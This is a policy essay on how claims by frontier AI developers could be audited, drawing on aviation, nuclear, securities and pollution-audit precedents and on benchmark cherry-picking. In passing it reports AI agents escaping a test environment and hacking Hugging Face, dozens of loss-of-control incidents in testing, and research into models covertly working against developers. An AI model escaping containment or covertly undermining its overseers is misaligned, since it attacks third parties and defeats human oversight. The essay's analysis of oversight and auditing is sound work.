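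The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Boeing had roughly 1,500 such employees, who had to confirm that the 737 MAX met federal safety rules. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

One new software system, MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and many of the FAA engineers responsible for the plane did not learn of the change. A US House committee later found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees acting as FAA delegates knew of this result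 but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying after the first crash. After the second, China and many other countries grounded it before the United States did. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA. Congress also tightened the rules on delegation.

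The FAA had every legal power it needed, but it learned about MCAS mostly from Boeing. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if it approved tests that developers had written and relied on their staff to interpret the results. The comparison is unfair to independent auditors in one respect, because Boeing's delegates worked for Boeing and depended on it for promotion, while a METR researcher inside Anthropic has another employer. The delegates more closely resemble the internal control teams that the White House Accord requires.

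### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest example in favour of private checking is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979 to check how safely each of them ran its plants. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down that March, and the utilities feared that one more accident anywhere would destroy public confidence in them all. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, recommends it as a model for AI.

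Every American nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, around twenty reviewers, some on loan from other plants, spend two weeks at each plant. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They report privately to the operator's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. The industry's chief executives hear one another's grades at a yearly meeting, so a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers whose opinion matters.

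Victor thinks this works because the reviewers know the job. He writes that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than nothing. He also credits INPO with keeping its work separate from regulation. INPO helps operators learn about new risks, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes binding rules and penalties.

INPO needed the NRC's help at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania that it had criticised for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that the problem lay with senior management, and rejected the company's first recovery plan as inadequate. The company's two top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem better than most people, but its criticism carried much more weight once the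 shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money.

Insurance adds financial pressure. American operators buy most of their property insurance from a mutual company they own together, which requires them to belong to INPO and bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades. If a plant burns down, the other owners share the cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they also have to contribute if an accident at another operator's plant harms the public. Each operator therefore has a direct financial reason to want the others' plants reviewed strictly.

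Reactors became far more reliable between 1980, when they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have, and the early 2000s, when they produced about 90%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but so do NRC rules and competition in electricity markets, and nobody can neatly separate their effects. Both INPO's peer reviews and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid and left only a thin inner lining.

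INPO is a better model for making AI development safer than for checking what developers tell the public, because its reviews are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from the campaign group Critical Mass, partly because operators might stop being candid if the reports were released. An AI company's customers would learn nothing from a confidential review, and the public would have to trust that someone with the full report would act on it.

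### What separated the cases

Explanations of why some industries police themselves well often include four conditions: members cannot leave, a public body approves the rules, someone can punish offenders, and one member's failure costs the others money.

| Checker | Could firms stay out? | Did a public body approve the rules? | Who could punish? | Did others share the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
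| NASD in the early 1990s | No | Yes, the SEC | NASD and SEC | No, the dealers shared the profits and investors lost |
| FINRA, for Madoff and Stanford | No, but some of their businesses fell outside its authority | Yes, the SEC | FINRA and SEC | Slightly |
| Boeing's delegates | No, Boeing needed FAA approval | Yes, the FAA | FAA | Slightly, since most of the commercial cost fell on Boeing |
| INPO | Not in practice, because of insurance | No | NRC, with INPO and the insurer adding pressure | Yes |

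The NASD, FINRA and Boeing cases met the first three conditions, at least on paper, and still went badly. INPO did best, although no public agency approved its standards. Four cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that the first three conditions are not enough. Shared losses give members a reason to look for problems at one another's firms. Before Madoff's fraud was exposed, brokers contributed to a fund for the customers of failed firms, but each paid a flat $150 a year, which was too little to make it worth paying for thorough inspections of competitors.

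Shared losses alone would not have made INPO effective. At Peach Bottom, it also mattered that a public agency with its own inspectors could close the plant.

### How the AI arrangements compare

No existing AI body in the United States requires developers to join. Nearly all the large developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk. An article in Lawfare points out that the forum has no statutory authority or government oversight, and that xAI is not a member. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also be voluntary. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) notes that he proposed a federally supervised body in April and that Google adopted a similar structure in June, but no such body exists. Illinois comes closest to compulsion by requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028.

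Public approval of the rules is also mostly missing. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the White House Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even if Congress put a public majority on an industry body's board, its public members might not stay independent. The Council on Foreign Relations paper describes a worry about FINRA called "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities.

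OpenAI's new agreements with outside evaluators go further than a promise to hire an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal models and systems. Apollo, for example, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. As far as the announcement shows, none of the four can fine OpenAI or stop a release. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to INPO's private advice than to a public audit.

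The agreements support the idea that companies respond to outside pressure. OpenAI announced them the same week California sued it, and said they would help it meet its commitments under the Accord. But OpenAI had already worked with outside evaluators for years, so neither the lawsuit nor the Accord fully explains the decision.

Shared losses are the hardest condition to judge. An AI disaster at one developer could lead to strict laws for all of them, much as the utilities feared in 1979. But most of the utilities had regional monopolies and did not compete for the same customers. If OpenAI stops training for a month, Anthropic and Google may gain, and each company has a reason to keep its discoveries to itself. Victor accepts that companies won't want to lend their best staff to a peer-review body or risk leaking their secrets, but he thinks there are enough worried engineers to staff one.

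A statute could make developers share losses. Suppose each of six companies had to pay up to $1 billion towards the damage from a catastrophe at any of the others, and one careless member had a one in a thousand chance of causing such a catastrophe each year. The other five would together expect to lose $5 million a year. An audit that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 million a year to them, which would pay for AAL-2 but not for several years of full access. Raising the $1 billion limit would give them a stronger reason to inspect, but they would also resist the higher limit more strongly.

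Victor would start with a consortium built by the big companies themselves, because he fears that the US government can no longer intervene credibly. Judging by Peach Bottom, the lack of a credible regulator is a serious weakness in his plan. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose that Congress create a new expert agency instead. They point out that the government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks through informal negotiations, so nobody outside learned what standard the companies had met. A new agency could publish its standards, but it would take time to create and would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

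### What public authorities can do about developers' claims

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with a right to require access to the model and its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

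A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each such model and normally have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. Both exceptions are understandable, but the first lets a developer rely on its own earlier judgement instead of a new outside check, and the second may apply often while evaluators are scarce. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

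This arrangement is close to what Steele wants. Private evaluators do much of the testing, while a public body can read the results, order more tests and punish deception. The FAA had similar powers over Boeing, and its oversight still failed. Whether this arrangement works will depend on how many people at the AI Office can tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

The UK AI Security Institute has strong technical staff but cannot demand access to models or block a launch. It tests models before release because developers agree to let it. Its tests can still contradict a safety claim. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took much longer for some newer models. In the United States, the federal government started its own evaluations of new models in August 2026. Le360's *OpenAI,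 Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that these are voluntary and that the government has not disclosed how they work.

The FTC can act against any American company whose statements deceive its customers. On 30 September Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the FTC could also punish companies that break their public promises in the Accord. That would help with a plain breach, such as hiring no auditor, but less with a commitment so loosely worded that almost any audit satisfies it.

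The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order governing the company's conduct and seek penalties if the company violates it. Such an order may require outside checks, which have a mixed record. After a 2012 settlement over its privacy promises, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor every two years. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During the two years PwC reviewed, Facebook had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their consent. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, which the private assessor could not have done, but the FTC had been receiving the assessor's reports throughout.

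California has gone furthest in court. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, according to the CBS News report *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

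Bonta's suit directly challenges a safety claim. He is suing under a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and also argues that the testing was a public nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit could force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would be only $200,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but could be much larger if it counted every misleading statement separately. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty.

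OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson points to the detailed technical and independent reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

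A lawsuit is a slow way to check a claim, and this one came four months after the attack. But a state investigator can issue a subpoena, which neither METR nor SecureBio can do. Bonta's office served one on OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is OpenAI's own count, and Bonta argues that the company's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of the problem.

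## Why audited firms disclose what flatters them

OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents became public through California's lawsuit. An influential economic theory implies that companies will disclose bad news without being sued, because silence makes people suspect the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose four developers have safeguards that deserve scores of 90, 70, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot publish a false one. Customers know the four scores but not which developer has which, and they trust each developer according to the score they expect it to have.

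If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 50. The developers with 90 and 70 would both do better by publishing. Once they do, customers know that a silent developer has either 30 or 10, so they assume 20. The developer with 30 now gains by publishing too. That leaves only the developer with 10, and customers can work out its score.

According to this theory, customers need protection from lies but not from omissions. The theory works fairly well when everyone knows that a result exists. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch post for the model, includes some tests that Astra lost. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat it by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and by 65.7 to 61.2 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. Customers could probably have found such results elsewhere, so OpenAI had little to gain by leaving them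 out.

### When silence pays

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has a result to hide. Suppose each of the four developers has only an even chance of having tested its safeguards. The ones that know they have 90 or 70 still publish. Among the silent developers, two in three have no result and deserve 50 points on average, while one in three is hiding a score of 30 or 10. Customers therefore assume

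(2 × 50 + 1 × 20) / 3 = 40.

A developer with 30 points stays silent because customers will then assume it has 40. If customers thought there was a 90% chance that each developer had run the test, they would assume a silent one had only about 22 points, and the developer with 30 would publish. An auditor could therefore pressure developers to publish by confirming which tests they had run, even if it couldn't reveal the results.

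Frontier developers run many internal tests that no outsider knows about. If a system card has no result for how well a model explains the synthesis of a nerve agent, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a result it disliked.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that firms can also benefit from silence when disclosure is costly. Suppose the cost of publishing is equivalent to losing 25 points of trust for each developer. The developer with 70 points is left with 45, which is still better than being mistaken for a weaker developer. The developer with 30 would be left with 5, so it stays silent. Customers can't tell it apart from the developer with 10, so they assume each has the average of 20.

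Disclosure can help rivals copy an AI developer's methods, help criminals misuse its models, and provide evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). These risks are real, but they also give a careless developer a respectable excuse for leaving things out.

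Finally, customers may not be suspicious enough. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattiest ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once the law forced them to carry labels, so some shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about an unlabelled bottle. People who buy AI systems may be warier, but they also have far more to read.

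### The best of ten

A developer can also mislead people without hiding a bad model, by testing several equally good ones and publishing the luckiest score. Suppose it has ten variants of a model that would all score 60% on a test if there were no luck involved. Chance moves each result up or down, independently and following a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If Φ(x) is the probability that one result falls less than x standard deviations above the true level, and φ(x) is the corresponding density, the best of the ten exceeds the true level on average by

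∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54 standard deviations.

The developer would therefore publish a score of about 63%. A rival that tested an equally good model once would publish 60% on average, and neither figure would be false. The advantage grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to about 2.0 for 27. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the developer can instead publish the lowest of the ten scores, about 57%.

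In practice, some variants are better than others, and choosing the best is a sensible way to develop a product. If the true differences between the ten variants are as large as the noise, the winner will score about 4.4 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. An auditor can separate the real part from luck by testing the winner again on new questions, since the luck will not carry over.

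### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two unnamed models, asks them to vote for the better answer and turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment on those scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It also sampled contests between January and March 2025 and found unreleased models competing under false names. Meta had 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. A developer could test many variants this way and publish the score of only one.

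To measure how much this helped, they entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from noise. LMArena also pointed out that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

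The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations are not much help, because the summary reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants and the main text reports about 50 points for twenty. LMArena says they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check. If its margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11. The best of 27 equally good models would then score about 21 points too high, which is far below 100 but enough to overtake several competitors.

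LMArena's best argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of luck on its score fades. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This should correct the leaderboard, but not the headlines on launch day. A developer could also test only ten variants, avoid the provisional mark and still get about three-quarters of the benefit of testing 27.

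Singh and colleagues want a ban on withdrawing scores. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena has an interest too, because it needs developers to keep submitting models.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, for example, what it can remember. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the other, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models, Astra kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

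OpenAI's launch table listed 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, but it left Astra's 62.7% score with the standard harness out of the table. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 7.8% also came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the unequal comparison without a warning.

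OpenAI has a reasonable case for its harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, whereas OpenAI's products keep it. Enabling the two settings raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. So 99.9% may well be the better guide to what a customer can do with Astra. But OpenAI had known since July how much the settings helped Sol, and it still compared Astra's score with the settings to Sol's score without them.

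The 99.9% was also the highest of six scores, one for each level of reasoning effort, and OpenAI disclosed that it reports the maximum. The lowest of the six was 96.7%, so reporting the maximum affected the result far less than the harness did.

Some of Astra's other scores changed within hours of publication, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Its rate of invented answers on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of the model's performance, and some changes favoured Anthropic. Anka Reuel and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not give the number of questions in that test. The number matters because luck alone could easily move a rate from 4% to 2% with 100 questions, but almost certainly not with 5,000.

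### A developer's model as its own judge

As Anthropic notes in *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. In September 2026 it published an internal measure, reporting that Claude, its family of models, had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures.

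The low February figure is mildly reassuring. If the rater often credited Claude with work that people had led, it should have found more than 1% in February too. But this holds only if Anthropic used the same rater, the same instructions and a similar mix of tasks in both months. An auditor could check by having people grade a random sample from each month without knowing the rater's results.

Surveying staff instead may not produce well-calibrated answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, cites the reviewers' own research on how hard such answers are to get.

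### What investors and regulators hear

A developer has reason to overstate its models' abilities to investors, who pay for capability, and to understate the models' dangers to regulators, who may restrict them. The same ability often matters to both groups, because a model that finds flaws in software can be used to secure a bank's systems or to steal from the bank.

A warning that a model is dangerously good at something is also good advertising. OpenAI advertised Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In the same post, it acknowledged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for the test and published an alarming result, so it did not play down the danger here.

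The speed of AI research can also be both a reason to buy a developer's shares and a reason to worry about the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as a business plan built on AI that improves its successors. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this, and Mowshowitz thinks it played down the danger quite a lot. However, CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe.

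A developer can also make a model look safer by running the tests for danger at a lower reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. If a developer used maximum effort for the tests it advertises and medium effort for a test of weapons knowledge, both results would be genuine, but readers would underestimate the danger. An auditor should check that the tests for danger used at least as much reasoning effort as the advertised tests.

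Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a public statement can be more credible than a private one when it has two audiences that would react in opposite ways. A developer that exaggerates its models' power in public may attract regulators, while one that plays it down may disappoint investors. This constraint weakens when the developer writes a separate document for each audience. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 and its statement to investors a day later covered different sides of the same threshold. An auditor who read both could ask the company to present them together.

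### What securities law adds

Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a company that sells shares may not make a false statement about anything important to investors. It also may not leave out an important fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, but investors who sue must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule. A developer that publishes nothing about its biology tests has therefore probably not broken it. Investors have a much better case if the developer announces that its model "passed our biology tests" when the model failed two of five.

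Judgements such as "this model has not reached CB-2" are harder to challenge. But in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements for share sales, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. An investor could use this argument against a developer that implied months of expert testing but had relied on a short quiz.

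The SEC's first cases against "AI-washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI, concerned much cruder claims than a true score that a company had picked from several. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims about AI that the SEC considered false. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto, a restaurant technology company, had misled people about a system for taking drive-through orders, since most orders still needed human help. Three months later, it accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising over $42 million by claiming that purchases were automated when contract workers were completing them by hand.

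The liability increases when a developer sells shares to the public. In November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), few of whom could evaluate a system card.

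Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a misleading registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's filing contained a seriously misleading safety claim and the shares fell to $60 when investors learned of it, buyers could seek up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, unless Anthropic showed that the fall had other causes. That liability would be far more worrying than a $1 million penalty in Illinois.

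Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated the claims reasonably, so they have their own reason to hire technical experts. An AI auditor could be liable too if it agreed to be named in the filing as having certified a claim. However, a system card is not normally part of the registration statement, so investors misled by one would usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5.

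The law encourages companies to warn investors about almost everything. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's 69,800 words on risk make up about 30% of its filing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards were adequate. General warnings like this give readers little to check. They can also mislead if a company describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on that ground over its warnings about the misuse of user data. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the case, which left the ruling in place.

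Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but not to everyone else. A small risk of an engineered pandemic might hardly affect the share price, so a company could argue that the risk was not important to investors.

### Rules that make selection harder

Medicine has had the same problem with selective disclosure. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, whereas the agency had judged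 only 51% positive. Turner and colleagues could discover this because companies had to register their trials with the agency beforehand.

An AI developer could register a test with an auditor before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The developer would record the version of the model, the questions, the harness, the level of effort, the number of attempts and the result that would count as crossing a danger threshold. It could not then move the threshold after seeing the score. But a developer could still run the test privately first and register it only if it liked the result. An auditor would need records of the developer's computing use to catch this. Someone also has to compare the report with the registered plan. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals, only nine had reported every outcome as planned.

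If developers had to report every run, they could no longer run a test ten times and publish only the best score, because readers could see all ten scores and average them. The rule would be difficult to apply during development, when a company may test a model automatically thousands of times. It should probably cover only runs of tests that the developer cites in public, on any version close to the released one. A developer could still choose an easy test or test half-heartedly.

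The rule could also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller who must disclose every test result may prefer not to test its product. A developer that suspects its model can help make a weapon might skip the test and truthfully report that it has no evidence that it can. Any rule about reporting danger tests therefore needs a minimum list of tests that the developer must run.

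Such a list could also require a developer to explain every gap. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has many dashes, mostly for competitors' models, and readers have to guess whether a dash means a test was impossible, too expensive or unwelcome. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he wants a similar norm for revised scores, with companies saying what they changed about the test. Explanations also make legal action easier, because a developer can be liable under Rule 10b-5 for giving a false reason for a gap, but not for the gap itself. However, developers could give the same vague reason every time, such as "withheld for security", which outsiders would find difficult to challenge without seeing what was withheld.

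## Whether an auditor paid by the developer can be candid

An auditor with full access could check whether a developer that withheld a result "for security" really had a security reason. But it might hesitate to publish the answer, because the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays its fee and decides whether to rehire it.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor discovers a serious weakness in a developer's biology safeguards. If it cares only about money, it will keep quiet when

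F > p × L.

Here F is the future income the auditor expects to lose by reporting the weakness, p is the chance that someone later exposes its silence, and L is what exposure would cost it.

Suppose the auditor earns $2 million a year from the developer after expenses. It expects to keep the contract for five more years if its report is favourable and to lose it otherwise, so F is $10 million. If it sees a 5% chance of exposure (p), which would cost it $60 million in damages and lost clients (L), then p × L is $3 million. That is less than F, so the auditor is financially better off staying silent.

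Different reforms change different terms:

| Reform | What changes | F against p × L | Does silence still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the auditor to two more years | F falls to $4 million | $4 million against $3 million | Yes, just |
| Let someone else choose the auditor | F falls to about zero | $0 against $3 million | No |
| Repeat some of the auditor's tests without warning | p rises to 20% | $10 million against $12 million | No, just |
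| Increase fines and damages | L rises to $150 million | $10 million against $7.5 million | Yes |

Paying the auditor from a common fund would not change any of these terms by itself. If the developer still chose the auditor, a strict auditor would still lose $10 million. Raising penalties above an auditor's total assets also has no further effect, since an auditor with $20 million cannot lose more than that. This limit matters for AI because many evaluators are small.

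Most auditors are probably less calculating than the formula implies. Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in 1997 that even honest auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. For example, an expert who hopes to work for a developer again may sincerely judge a borderline answer about a nerve agent to be harmless. The threat of exposure won't deter someone who doesn't think they are doing anything wrong. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer should help with both deliberate and unconscious leniency.

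### Shopping among honest auditors

A bad developer that is allowed to hire several auditors and publish only one result can get a good report even if every auditor is fully candid.

Suppose each auditor wrongly passes a deficient developer 20% of the time, and the auditors' mistakes are independent. A developer that tries three of them fails to get a pass only if all three notice the problem, so its chance of a pass is

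1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

A pass is weaker evidence that a developer is sound if developers can try several auditors. If half of all developers are sound, and each auditor passes a sound developer 90% of the time, a developer that passes a single audit has about an 82% chance of being sound. If developers can try three auditors, the chance falls to about 67%.

Auditors that use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from shopping. But a developer can also read auditors' earlier reports and choose the most lenient one. The simplest remedy is for auditors to announce every engagement when it starts, so that readers notice if a report never appears.

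### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when firms lose control over their auditors. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to hire private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

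The scheme's rules were fairly strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

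The experiment covered the 473 plants in two regions that had to hire such an auditor. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's measurements.
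4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its figures matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Auditors reported that only 7% of plants under the old rules exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were slightly below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

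The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

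Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, although the auditors' pollution figures rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, an auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked its figures. They also warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might begin to collude with auditors after a few years.

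The researchers later promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

### From factories to AI developers

The same audit firms were honest under one set of incentives and dishonest under another. In AI auditing, changing who chooses the auditors and who checks their work may therefore achieve more than selecting auditors for their character or qualifications.

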